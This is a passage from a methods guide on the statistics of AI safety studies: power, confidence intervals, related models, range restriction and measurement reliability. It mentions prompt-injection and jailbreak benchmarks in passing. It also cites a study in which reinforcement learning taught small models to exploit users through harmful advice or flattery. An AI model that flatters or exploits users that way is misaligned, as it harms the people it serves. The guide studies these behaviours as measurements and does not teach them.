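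Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy, because studies detect fewer real effects but still raise false alarms in 5% of cases with no effect. Suppose that half of the relations a field tests are zero and the other half have a correlation of 0.5. By formulas that Maxwell and colleagues reproduce, about 14% of the significant results from ten-model panels would be false alarms, compared with 6% if every study had 80% power. Of the non-significant results, 42% would miss a real correlation, compared with 17% at 80% power.

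### How many models pin a correlation down

A study may have enough models to detect a correlation but too few to estimate it precisely. Maxwell and colleagues give the example of a study with 84 participants, which has 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.30. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.48, so the true value could be anywhere from almost negligible to fairly substantial. With 29 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73.

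Suppose a study has just 80% power for the expected effect, and its estimate equals that effect. On Fisher's scale, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval then reaches 70% of the way back to zero, because the estimate is 2.80 standard errors from zero and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

To plan for precision, the team fixes a precision target h, the greatest half-width it will accept. Bonett and Wright start from the approximate standard error of r, (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 3). Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to h and solving for n gives

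n = 3 + (1 − ρ²)² × (1.96/h)²

where ρ is the correlation that the team expects. This first estimate is slightly off because it treats the interval as symmetric. The second stage corrects it. Round the first estimate up to a whole number n₀, calculate the half-width h₀ that the Fisher interval would really have with n₀ models, and rescale:

n = 3 + (n₀ − 3) × (h₀/h)²

For an expected correlation of 0.7 and a target half-width of 0.2, the first estimate is 28 models. With 28 models, the Fisher interval for r = 0.7 runs from 0.44 to 0.85, a half-width of 0.204, which is slightly above the target. The correction gives 3 + 25 × (0.204/0.2)² = 29.06, which rounds up to 30 models. Bonett and Wright compared the two-stage answer with the true minimum in 48 settings for Pearson's r and found that it was either exact or one too high.

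The table gives the first estimate, rounded up, and then the corrected number.

| Expected correlation | Half-width 0.1 | Half-width 0.2 | Half-width 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 388 → 385 | 100 → 97 | 46 → 44 |
| 0.5 | 220 → 219 | 58 → 57 | 28 → 27 |
| 0.7 | 103 → 105 | 28 → 30 | 15 → 15 |

Readers can check an entry by substituting it into the formula for the Fisher interval. With 57 models and r = 0.5, the standard error is 1/√54 = 0.136. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.136 = 0.267 on Fisher's scale gives an interval of 0.283 to 0.816, which converts to correlations of 0.28 to 0.67. The half-width is 0.199, just inside the target.

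Halving the confidence interval's half-width takes about four times as many models, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models. At an expected correlation of zero, the required number rises from 97 to 385. A team that doubles its panel from ten models to twenty still has a half-width of 0.44 if the observed correlation is zero.

Ten models are too few to reliably reach even the coarsest precision in the table, a confidence interval half-width of 0.3. They reach it only if the observed correlation is about 0.80 or stronger.

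Spearman's correlation needs somewhat more models than Pearson's because its standard error is larger. For a half-width of 0.1, Bonett and Wright's required sample size rises from 219 to 246 at an expected correlation of 0.5, and from 105 to 129 at 0.7.

Strong correlations are much easier to measure. For example, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the AI models in published papers lagged behind the best models of the time, so they needed to show that the index agrees with other measures of ability. Across 53 models, the index's correlation with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was 0.934, with an interval from 0.889 to 0.962.

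The half-width is less than 0.04, but most of that precision comes from the strength of the correlation. With the same 53 models and an observed correlation of zero, the half-width would be 0.27. Ten models with an observed correlation of 0.934 would give an interval from 0.74 to 0.98, which is narrow enough for many purposes. Two measures of general ability are likely to correlate this strongly, but a safety metric and a capability index usually do not, so a safety study cannot count on the same precision.

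Other recent panels are smaller. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, correlated its scores with the Epoch index across 24 models. For two of its scores, the rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82 at every forecast horizon. The Bonett-Wright formula gives a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.71 across 24 models. We can be confident that more capable models forecast better, but much less confident about how strong the relation is.

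*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) correlated 15 measures of models' preferences with capability across 20 models, then repeated the analysis with six other measures of capability. Fourteen of the 15 correlations kept their sign in all seven analyses. This is good evidence that the choice of capability measure did not produce the results, but every analysis used the same 20 models, so the repetition did not increase the sample size.

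### Why the interval often turns out wider than planned

The formulas above use the expected correlation, but the final confidence interval uses the one the team observes. With 57 models and a true correlation of 0.5, the interval's half-width will be 0.2 or less only if the observed correlation is at least 0.495. The observed correlation will fall below that by chance almost half the time, making the interval wider than the target.

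The probability of meeting the target is called assurance. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (Shu and Zou, 2022) notes that a plan based on average width has an assurance of only 50%. *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (Novikov, 2018) found the same in simulations of several kinds of estimate. For the average of a normally distributed quantity, the usual formula gave 62 observations for a 95% interval half a standard deviation wide, but the interval was narrow enough only about 45% of the time. Raising the assurance to 80% required 73 observations, and raising it to 90% required 78.

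The calculation for a correlation has two steps. First, find the weakest observed correlation that would still meet the target with n models. Then find the probability of observing one at least that strong, using the normal distribution on Fisher's scale. If the first number of models gives too low a probability, increase it and try again. For a true correlation of 0.5 and a target of 0.2, the results are:

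| Assurance | Models |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 57 |
| 80% | 68 |
| 90% | 73 |
| 100% | 97 |

The last row is possible because the Fisher interval is widest when the observed correlation is zero. A panel that meets the target at zero also meets it at every other correlation, so the 97 models from the first row of the earlier table are always enough.

### Choosing the precision target

It is better to choose the target precision by asking which values of the correlation would change the decision the study should inform. A round number such as 0.1 is a poor target unless someone needs that much precision.

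Suppose a team has built a test of whether agents resist hidden instructions. The team will describe the benchmark as largely a capability test if the true correlation between its scores and capability is 0.7 or more, and as a separate measure if the correlation is 0.3 or less. It chose 0.7 because Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68. Both cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but the team can defend them before the study.

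The least useful result would be an interval that contains both 0.3 and 0.7. These values are 0.4 apart, so an interval with a half-width below 0.2 cannot contain both. The worst case is an observed correlation near 0.5, midway between them, and the table gives 57 models for an expected correlation of 0.5.

Working on Fisher's scale gives a slightly smaller number and does not require a guess about the correlation. There the two cut-offs become 0.310 and 0.867, a distance of 0.558, and the interval has the same length, 3.92/√(n − 3), whatever the observed correlation. Setting the two equal gives

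n = 3 + (3.92/0.558)² = 52.4

so 53 models are enough to exclude at least one cut-off every time.

Some decisions depend on only one end of the interval. Shu and Zou, who work on medical tests, ask how many patients would give a 90% chance that the lower limit for a test's accuracy is above 0.8, the point at which they would call the test good. For a correlation, the equivalent formula with 80% assurance is

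n = 3 + (2.80/(artanh(ρ) − artanh(ρ₀)))²

where ρ₀ is the value that the lower limit must exceed. Gringras and Salahshoor had committed in advance to discussing the mismatch between the two measures if their correlation fell below 0.80. For a true correlation of 0.934, 26 models would have given an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.80, so their 53 were ample. Setting ρ₀ to zero turns the formula into the ordinary power calculation.

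A study meant to show that safety is unrelated to capability needs a different plan, because a non-significant result is not enough. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) describes the standard solution, an equivalence test. The researcher first states the largest effect that would still be negligible, then tests at the 5% level by checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely within that limit on both sides of zero.

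If the true correlation is exactly zero, a study needs about 93 models for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3, and about 32 for limits of −0.5 and 0.5. Ten models are too few for either, because even if their observed correlation were exactly zero, the 90% confidence interval would run from −0.55 to 0.55.

### Planning without a good guess

Most of these formulas require an expected value for the correlation that the study sets out to measure. Bonett and Wright suggest taking a range of plausible values from earlier research or expert opinion and calculating the number of models needed at both ends. Correlations closer to zero require more models, so the cautious choice is the value in the range closest to zero, or zero itself if the range includes it.

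For AI safety metrics, the range usually does include zero. The correlation of 0.29 in the previous section's ten-model example is a poor value to enter into the formula for a follow-up study, because the interval around it included zero and ruled out very little. Planning at zero adds relatively few models in this case. For a half-width of 0.2, an expected correlation of 0.29 requires about 82 models and zero requires 97.

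A small pilot study is also a poor way to find a planning value for the correlation. Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues (2017), in *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments*, examined the pilots of 5 to 20 animals that are common in biology. If one of five animals responds to a treatment, the 95% interval for the true response rate runs from 0.5% to 71.6%. Sorzano and colleagues consider pilots of this size acceptable as long as researchers know how imprecise the results are. A pilot with a few models still works well for finding broken prompts, estimating costs and checking that scores are not all at the ceiling.

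### Adding models in stages

Another approach is to begin with a modest panel, calculate the interval, and add models until it is narrow enough. Kelley, Darku and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients*, developed a method of this kind that needs no expected correlation and does not assume normal data. After each stage, it estimates V, which is n times the variance of the observed correlation, and stops when

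n ≥ (1.96/h)² × (V + 1/n)

The 1/n term makes it harder to stop too early on a small sample. In the paper's example, the target is a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05. The study starts with 40 people and adds ten at a time, stopping at 1,500 with a correlation of −0.117 and an interval from −0.167 to −0.067.

The method works well for large samples. In simulations with normal data, a true correlation of 0.5 and a target half-width of 0.05, about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. With a target of 0.1, the studies stopped after an average of 204 observations and coverage dropped to 90%. With skewed data it was 88%. Kelley and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the interval formula, which underestimates the variance, rather than to the staging. In tests with 90% intervals on the same kind of normal data, a version based on the Fisher transformation had 87% coverage,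 compared with 81% for the original.

None of these simulations used panels as small as those in safety studies, where stopping early can overstate the correlation. The width of a Fisher interval depends only on the number of models and the strength of the observed correlation. If a team with a target half-width of 0.3 first checks the interval at ten models, it will stop there only if the observed correlation is at least 0.80 in either direction. When the true correlation is 0.5, that happens about 7% of the time, and each of those studies will overstate the correlation by at least 0.3.

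Stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate. If the true correlation is zero and a team tests after 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38 models, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 14%, instead of the 5% for a single test.

The safest way to add models in stages is to fix the final number of models, a closing date or a budget in advance, so that the correlation doesn't affect when the team stops. The team can still publish interim results, as long as they don't affect the decision to continue. It should also write down the order in which models will join before it sees any scores. Otherwise someone can, perhaps without meaning to, choose the next model because it is likely to fit the pattern so far.

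If the team does want a stopping rule based on interval width, it should delay the first check until the panel is large enough that even a modest correlation would end the study. For a target half-width of 0.3, a first check at 33 models would end the study if the observed correlation were about 0.38 or stronger. The maximum would be 44 models, where the interval is narrow enough whatever the correlation. The report should give the number of checks and the correlation at each one.

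### When the plan needs more models than exist

The team with the hidden-instruction test needs 53 models, or about 59 if it uses Spearman's correlation. Enough models exist, since the April 2026 data that Gringras and Salahshoor used had capability scores for about 165. But only 53 of those also had an Arena rating, even though a model can get one just by answering questions in text. Panels for agent tests are even smaller. Wang and colleagues assembled at most 22 models, many of them related.

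The team could accept a coarser target. With 22 models, the half-width is about 0.42 if the observed correlation is zero, 0.33 if it is 0.5 and 0.24 if it is 0.7. That still permits a decision when the result is clear, as the table shows:

| Models | The interval excludes 0.7 if r is below | The interval excludes 0.3 if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 22 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

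If the observed correlation falls between the two values in a row, the interval contains both cut-offs and the team cannot decide. If the true correlation were 0.2, the interval from 22 unrelated models would exclude 0.7 about 83% of the time, compared with 42% for ten such models. If the true correlation were 0.5, the interval from 22 models would contain both cut-offs slightly more than half the time. The team should decide before the study what it will do if this happens.

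A lower confidence level would also reduce the number of models needed. With 80% intervals, 25 models would be enough to separate the two cut-offs. But one in five such intervals misses the true value, so this is reasonable only if a wrong decision is easy to reverse.

The second choice is to change the question. The team could test every model with and without a new defence to see whether it helps each one resist hidden instructions. Each model is then compared with itself, as in Jittham's test of pressure from users and the other designs covered in a later section. The answer would be useful, but it would not settle whether the benchmark measures capability.

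The third choice is to describe the available models and claim nothing about others. Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* lists several legitimate reasons for a sample size, including having measured almost every member of a finite population and having run out of resources. If a company can buy only 22 suitable models and tests them all, the observed correlation describes every model it could buy. The confidence interval for a wider class of models is irrelevant to that claim, but errors in measuring each model still matter. The result may not hold for models released next year.

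Limited resources are an acceptable reason for testing only 22 models, provided that the team reports the resulting loss of precision. "We tested the 22 models we could run, so the half-width of the confidence interval could be as large as 0.42" is more informative than a power calculation whose effect size was chosen to make 22 models look sufficient.

### Power calculated after the study

When a study finds no significant correlation, a reviewer may ask for its power. Some researchers respond by entering the observed correlation into the power formula as if it were the true one. For the ten-model example with r = 0.29, this "observed power" is about 12%. Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power adds no information about the study beyond the p-value, because for a given test it depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a larger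 p-value to a lower power.

Observed power is misleading as evidence that there is no effect. If two studies of ten models find correlations of 0.29 and 0.5, neither result is significant, and the observed powers are 12% and 31%. The usual argument is that a non-significant result from a high-powered study is good evidence of no effect. By that argument, the second study would provide better evidence that the true correlation is zero, even though its data are less compatible with zero.

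The true correlation can exceed the smallest detectable correlation even when a result is not significant. With ten models, the smallest correlation detectable with 80% power is 0.79. An observed correlation of 0.6 is not significant, but its confidence interval extends to 0.89. The data therefore do not rule out a true correlation of 0.89, even though the study had 96% power to detect one that large.

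Power is useful before a study, when researchers calculate it for an effect they would not want to miss. After the data are collected, Hoenig and Heisey recommend using the confidence interval instead. Maxwell and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacob Cohen's suspicion that researchers leave intervals out because they are "so embarrassingly large". Intervals are usually that large with ten models, and readers need to see this.

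## Choosing the models and saying what they stand for

The intervals in the previous two sections assume that the panel is a random sample from a wider class of models. Few safety studies use such a sample. In most, researchers test the models they can access and afford, then describe the result as if it applied to AI models in general.

A study can make one of two kinds of claim. A fixed-panel claim, such as "among these ten models, the more capable ones resisted fewer attacks", is about the named models only. A population claim, such as "more capable models resist fewer attacks", is about a wider class of models and treats the panel as a sample of that class. The two claims need different confidence intervals, even when they are based on the same scores.

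### Fixed or sampled models, fixed or sampled items

Researchers face the same choice about items. They may care only about the 500 tasks in a benchmark, or they may treat those tasks as a sample of a kind of work. Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, combines the two choices into four cases:

| Models | Items | What the result describes | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
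| Fixed | Fixed | These models on these items | None from models or items |
| Fixed | Sampled | These models on items of this kind | Items |
| Sampled | Fixed | Models of this kind on these items | Models |
| Sampled | Sampled | Models of this kind on items of this kind | Both |

In the first case, the result is exact except for noise from rerunning or regrading the models. Huang recommends reporting it without a sampling interval and showing how much it changes when one model is left out. The Fisher interval applies to the third case.

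Huang worked through the cases with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and the 134 entries on its leaderboard that had complete results. The question was how often two entries score within five percentage points of each other. The 134 entries form 8,911 pairs, and 15.9% of the pairs were that close. The width of the 95% interval around this figure depends on what the analysis treats as a sample:

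| Treated as sampled | Width of the interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No interval |
| The 8,911 pairs, as if they were independent | 1.5 |
| Tasks | 2.1 |
| Entries | 3.6 to 4.3, depending on the method |
| Entries and groups of related tasks | 4.8 |

The 1.5-point interval is too narrow for any claim about other entries, because the pairs are not independent. Each entry appears in 133 pairs, so one unusual entry affects all of them. When Huang accounted for the shared entries, the intervals were 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide.

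In an artificial population whose true value was known, the narrow intervals, which treated pairs as independent, contained that value only 31% of the time with 40 entries (780 pairs) and 16% of the time with 160 entries (12,720 pairs). Intervals that accounted for pairs sharing entries contained it 93% to 94% of the time.

Ten models form 45 pairs, but a safety study in which two benchmarks agree on the order of 36 of those pairs still has a sample size of ten.

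### When the panel contains every model

Some researchers object that they tested every existing frontier model, so none are left to sample. This is correct for a claim about those models alone, as with the company that tested all 22 models it could buy.

Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with the finite-population correction. When a panel of n models is a random sample from a class of N, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

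√(1 − n/N)

For ten models and an observed correlation of 0.5, applying this factor on Fisher's scale gives roughly these intervals:

| Models in the class | 95% interval for the correlation in that class |
|---|---|
| 10 | Exactly 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.24 to 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| 165 | −0.17 to 0.85 |
| No limit | −0.19 to 0.86 |

The 165 is roughly the number of models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. The correction makes almost no difference for a class that large.

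The objection fails when readers want to apply the result to models that do not exist yet, which is usually why they read the study. A rule for next year's products or a theory of how safety changes with capability covers an open-ended set of models, so N has no limit and the full interval applies. Even the full interval assumes that future models will resemble draws from the process that produced today's. If developers change how they train, the error could be larger, by an amount that no formula can calculate.

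Chance also affects which models exist today. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained the same way are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so a developer that repeated the same training could have released a model with different weaknesses.

### Why related models carry less information

A lineage is a group of models that share a base model, a release or a training pipeline. Models from one lineage often behave alike, so a second model from the same lineage adds less information than one from a new lineage would. In an extreme case, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, many of them modified copies of a few base models. It warns that treating such entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

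The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the standard measure of how alike models from the same developer are. It is the share of the variance in scores that is due to differences between developers. An ICC of 0 means that models from the same developer are no more alike than models from different developers, and an ICC of 1 means that all models from the same developer have the same score.

To see how resemblance affects a correlation, suppose that capability and safety are truly unrelated, and rescale both scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then the average of one product per model, capability times safety. For two models from different developers, these products are unrelated. For two models from the same developer, they are related only if the models resemble each other on both scores, and the correlation between the products is ICC₁ × ICC₂. With m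 models from each developer, every product has m − 1 related partners, so

variance of r ≈ (1/n) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC₁ × ICC₂)

Dividing n by the second bracket gives the effective number of models, which is how many unrelated models would be equally informative.

Suppose a panel has two models from each of five developers, and both ICCs are 0.7. The bracket is 1 + 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.49, so the ten models count as 10/1.49 = 6.7 unrelated models. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the Fisher formula with 6.7 models gives an interval from −0.44 to 0.92, compared with −0.19 to 0.86 for ten unrelated models.

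Adding a second model from each of the five developers therefore raises the effective number of models only from 5 to 6.7. Adding more models from the same developers would never raise it above 5/0.49, or about ten.

This calculation is approximate because it assumes a true correlation of zero and the same number of models from each developer, and because the Fisher formula was not designed for fractional sample sizes. An equally defensible version keeps n at ten and multiplies the standard error by √1.49, which gives an interval of −0.34 to 0.90. If the groups are unequal, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n.

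The example correlating InjecAgent robustness with GPQA scores shows how much this can matter. Among the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues published both scores, a standard analysis of variance gives an ICC of about 0.68 for robustness and 0.39 for GPQA. OpenAI's six models all scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on robustness, while Meta's three scored between 0.31 and 0.35. The panel of ten had five OpenAI models and five from other developers, so m is (5² + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/10 = 3. The bracket is 1 + 2 × 0.68 × 0.39 = 1.53, and the ten models count as about 6.5 independent ones. The interval for the observed correlation of 0.29, which was −0.42 to 0.78, widens to about −0.64 to 0.87.

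An ICC calculated from eight developers is very uncertain, and other evidence suggests a range of values. When Wang and colleagues adjusted safety for capability across a larger panel, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. On the leaderboard that Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied, the submitter's identity explained only about 9% of the variance, although submitters there are often individuals who modified someone else's model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared 150 models trained on 25 mixtures of data. Models that shared a mixture had more similar weaknesses, but their correlation was on average only 0.032 higher than that of models trained on different mixtures. A study should therefore report the effective number of models for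 several plausible ICCs.

Because the formula multiplies the two ICCs, a low value for either one removes most of the problem. A team can't change how strongly safety scores cluster by developer, but it can choose a weak and a strong model from each developer so that capability hardly clusters.

Averages lose more information than correlations, because their formula contains only one ICC. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five models to classify about 65,000 software packages and took a majority vote. The models' answers correlated at about 0.52, so the five votes were equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.52) = 1.6 independent votes.

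Models from different developers can also be related, because they often train on similar text and some learn from another developer's outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which models from different providers gave the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. Grouping by developer does not remove this dependence, so an effective number based on developers may still be too high.

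### Worked case: 28 models, 16 lineages, 7 developers

Merrill and colleagues checked their result at several levels of grouping, which few studies do. In their main test, which used forecasts about a simulated strategy game, they found a Spearman correlation of −0.42 between capability and forecast quality across 28 models.

Several of those models are closely related. Two of the Mistral entries were the same model under different names, two Grok entries differed only in whether reasoning was on, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are three sizes of one release. Merrill and colleagues sorted the 28 models into 16 release lineages from seven developers and repeated the analysis with one model from each lineage. The intervals below come from the Bonett-Wright formula.

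| Panel | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 28 | −0.42 | −0.69 to −0.04 |
| Most capable model in each lineage | 16 | −0.68 | −0.89 to −0.22 |
| Least capable model in each lineage | 16 | −0.55 | −0.83 to −0.04 |
| Most capable model from each developer | 7 | −0.54 | −0.93 to 0.42 |

The correlation became stronger with 16 models, so near-duplicates did not create the result. If it had stayed at −0.42, the interval would have run from −0.77 to 0.12, which includes zero.

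To check whether the result depended on which model represented each lineage, Merrill and colleagues also picked one model per lineage at random 10,000 times. Every correlation was negative, with a median of −0.61, and the middle 90% lay between −0.76 and −0.46. That range is narrower than the intervals in the table because it covers only the choice of representative, not how the correlation might differ with 16 other lineages.

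The choice of model made more difference in a second test, on historical measles outbreaks. The correlation was −0.53 with the most capable model in each lineage and −0.32 (not significant) with the least capable.

Merrill and colleagues also looked within single developers, where training methods are more alike and differences in capability stand out more clearly. For OpenAI's ten models the correlation was −0.80, with a bootstrap interval from −0.99 to −0.28 and a permutation p-value of 0.008. This analysis used only the four of six question types in which quantities often decline, so the fair comparison is with the 28-model correlation for those four types, −0.51, rather than −0.42. The OpenAI result is good evidence that the pattern does not come only from differences between developers. But it covers only OpenAI's models, and even its wide interval is probably too narrow because three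 of the ten models belong to one release.

Anthropic's five models had a correlation of −0.82 and a p-value of 0.13. The paper wrongly calls 0.13 the "natural floor" for five models. By its own formula, the smallest possible p-value for five models without ties is 0.017. Two of the five models have the same capability score, which doubles the number of orderings that count as perfect and raises the floor to 4/120 = 0.033. That is still low enough for five models to reach significance. The reported p-value is 0.13 because 16 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one.

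The evidence supports a negative correlation for models like these, but the strength of the correlation is much less certain. When the researchers left out one developer at a time, the main correlation stayed between −0.35 and −0.53. Without OpenAI's models, 18 models remained and the correlation of −0.37 was no longer significant.

### Resampling whole developers

A clustered bootstrap also accounts for related models, by drawing whole developers instead of single models. If a draw includes Meta twice, all of Meta's models are included twice. The method doesn't require an estimate of the ICC, and it works with groups of any size.

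Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test. After they adjusted for capability, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, and resampling the eight developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation is clearly positive, but it could be weak or nearly perfect.

With few developers, these intervals are usually too narrow. In the simpler case of averaging a score over five developers with equal numbers of models, the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by a factor of √(4/5) and in effect uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the small-sample value of 2.78. The interval is therefore only about 63% as wide as it should be. With eight developers, it is about 78% as wide as it should be. The problem is often worse for a correlation, especially when one developer supplies a third of the models, because about a third of resamples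 leave that developer out.

A panel from five developers is too small for the clustered bootstrap to provide the main interval. An interval based on the effective number of models is better, followed by a list of the correlations with each developer left out in turn. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity (how often a model recognises harmless records as harmless) was 0.02 across 18 models. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39.

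### The range of capability in the panel

The correlation between capability and safety scores depends on how widely capability varies in the panel. If all the models are about equally capable, capability can explain little of the difference in those scores, even when it matters a great deal across a wider range. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Let u be the standard deviation of capability in the panel divided by its standard deviation in the wider class. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and the team selects models only on capability, the expected correlation in the panel is

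r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the wider class. For normally distributed capability scores, the formula gives:

| Models chosen | If r is 0.5 in the wider class | If r is 0.7 in the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole range | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| From the top half | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| From the top fifth | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| From the top and bottom fifths only | 0.65 | 0.82 |

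A study of leading models can therefore find a correlation of 0.26 while a study of all models finds 0.5, and each result can be correct for its own class of models. The InjecAgent example fits this pattern. Across all 18 models, Pearson's r between GPQA and robustness was 0.41. The ten models with the highest GPQA scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 points, compared with 13.9 for all 18, so u is 0.73. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.31 for the ten, and the observed value was 0.29. With so few models, such a close match is partly luck.

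Choosing only very weak and very strong models has the opposite effect. It raises the power of a ten-model panel from 31% to just over 50% when the correlation in the wider class is 0.5, so it is a reasonable design for testing whether a relation exists. But it tends to produce a correlation of 0.65, which overstates the relation in the wider class. The design also leaves the middle of the range empty, so the study can't detect a safety score that rises with capability and then falls.

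Researchers can restrict the range without intending to. Merrill and colleagues excluded three models because too few of their answers were in the requested format. They later tried to add three small models, but two failed the same requirement on every question set they attempted. The result therefore applies to models that can do the task at all, which in their data means models scoring roughly 115 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

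Missing models can also affect the interval. In Wang and colleagues' study, two models that took the jailbreak test had no AgentHarm score because they could not complete its tool-using procedure. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the developer-level interval would have been −0.22 to 0.90 instead of 0.17 to 0.97.

### Repeated training is a different kind of sample

A confidence interval computed from repeated measurements of the same models can look like evidence about new ones. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, for example, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) took 11 small open models from four developers and trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. In their three simulated settings, some users gave high ratings to harmful advice or flattery. The researchers trained every model three times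 in each setting, with different random seeds, and measured how far it learned to exploit those users.

In the setting where the model acts as a therapist, larger models became less exploitative, with a Spearman correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the other two settings, larger models became more exploitative, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

The paper gives a 95% bootstrap interval from −0.84 to −0.57 for the therapy setting. To produce it, Eshuijs and colleagues picked one of the three training runs at random for each model and recalculated the correlation, keeping the same 11 models throughout. The interval therefore shows how much the correlation might change if someone retrained these 11 models. (The estimate lies at the very edge of its own interval, probably because single runs are noisier than the average of three and so give weaker correlations.)

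For the correlation in a wider class of models, the Bonett-Wright formula gives an interval of −0.97 to −0.39, without adjusting for the fact that five of the 11 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The interval is still entirely negative, but it is twice as wide as the one based on training runs. With a weaker correlation, an interval based on training runs could exclude zero when one based on models would not.

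The paper also reports leave-one-out ranges. For the setting with political questions, the range for size is 0.12 to 0.56, but the full correlation is 0.72. Dropping one model at a time normally produces some values above the full correlation and some below it, so the range and the full correlation probably come from different calculations. The full correlation warrants caution until someone reconciles the two.

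### Choosing the panel before scoring

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. Before the team sees any safety scores, it should write down how it will choose the models. A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. **State the claim.** Write one sentence that names the models or the class of models the result will describe. For a population claim, say whether the class includes future models.

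2. **List the eligible models on a fixed date.** Use criteria that have nothing to do with safety scores, such as access, price, tool support and a published capability score. This list is the sampling frame. Without one, or a good argument that the panel resembles a random draw, Huang advises against making any population claim.

3. **Record each model's lineage.** Note the developer, base model, release and reasoning setting, and merge entries that are the same model under two names. Public records are often incomplete. Of the 134 SWE-bench entries, 43 did not name the underlying model. For downloadable models, the weights can fill some gaps. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests that compare two models' weights, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. Their tests count two models as independent if they started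 from separate random weights, even if one later learned from the other's outputs, so they miss some of the relationships that matter here.

4. **Draw the panel at random within capability bands.** For ten models, a team could divide the list into five bands and draw two from each, taking no lineage twice while unused ones remain. This covers the whole range and limits the loss from related models. It also justifies the finite-population correction for claims about current models. If the list has 16 lineages and the team draws ten, an observed correlation of 0.5 has an interval from about 0.10 to 0.76 for those 16.

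5. **Set the rule for failed runs.** Merrill and colleagues included a model in most of their analyses only if it gave usable forecasts for at least 80% of the series. Name the replacement for each model in advance, from the same band, and report every model that dropped out.

6. **Fix the analysis.** Choose the type of correlation, the main interval and the ICCs for the effective number of models. Commit to reporting the result with one model per lineage and with each developer left out.

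7. **Publish the plan with a date that others can verify.** Wang and colleagues did much of this in a late stage of their study. They named 17 further candidate models and set eligibility rules that did not depend on the results. But they planned each stage after seeing the previous one, and nobody had independently dated their notes, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

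## Measuring each model precisely enough

A model's benchmark score is an estimate of how the model behaves and would change somewhat with different prompts, a second run or another grader. This measurement noise makes the correlation across a panel of models look weaker than it is. Testing each model on more items removes some of the noise, which helps only if the noise is large compared with the differences between models.

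### Reliability and attenuation

Treat each observed score as a true score, the value that endless testing would give, plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to the true scores, the variances add:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of noise

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in the models' true scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each observed score has a standard error of 5 points, reliability is 225/(225 + 25) = 0.90.

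A correlation is the covariance of two scores (the average product of their deviations) divided by both standard deviations. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but makes each standard deviation larger by a factor of 1/√reliability. Therefore

observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

This shrinkage is called attenuation. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.60 × √0.63, or about 0.48.

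Testing each model on more items brings the observed correlation closer to the true one, but it does not shorten the confidence interval on Fisher's scale, where the length depends only on the number of models. The table shows the effect for ten models on an invented safety benchmark. Their true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the capability score is free of noise, and the true correlation is 0.5.

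| Items per model | Standard error (points) | Reliability | Expected correlation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 26% |
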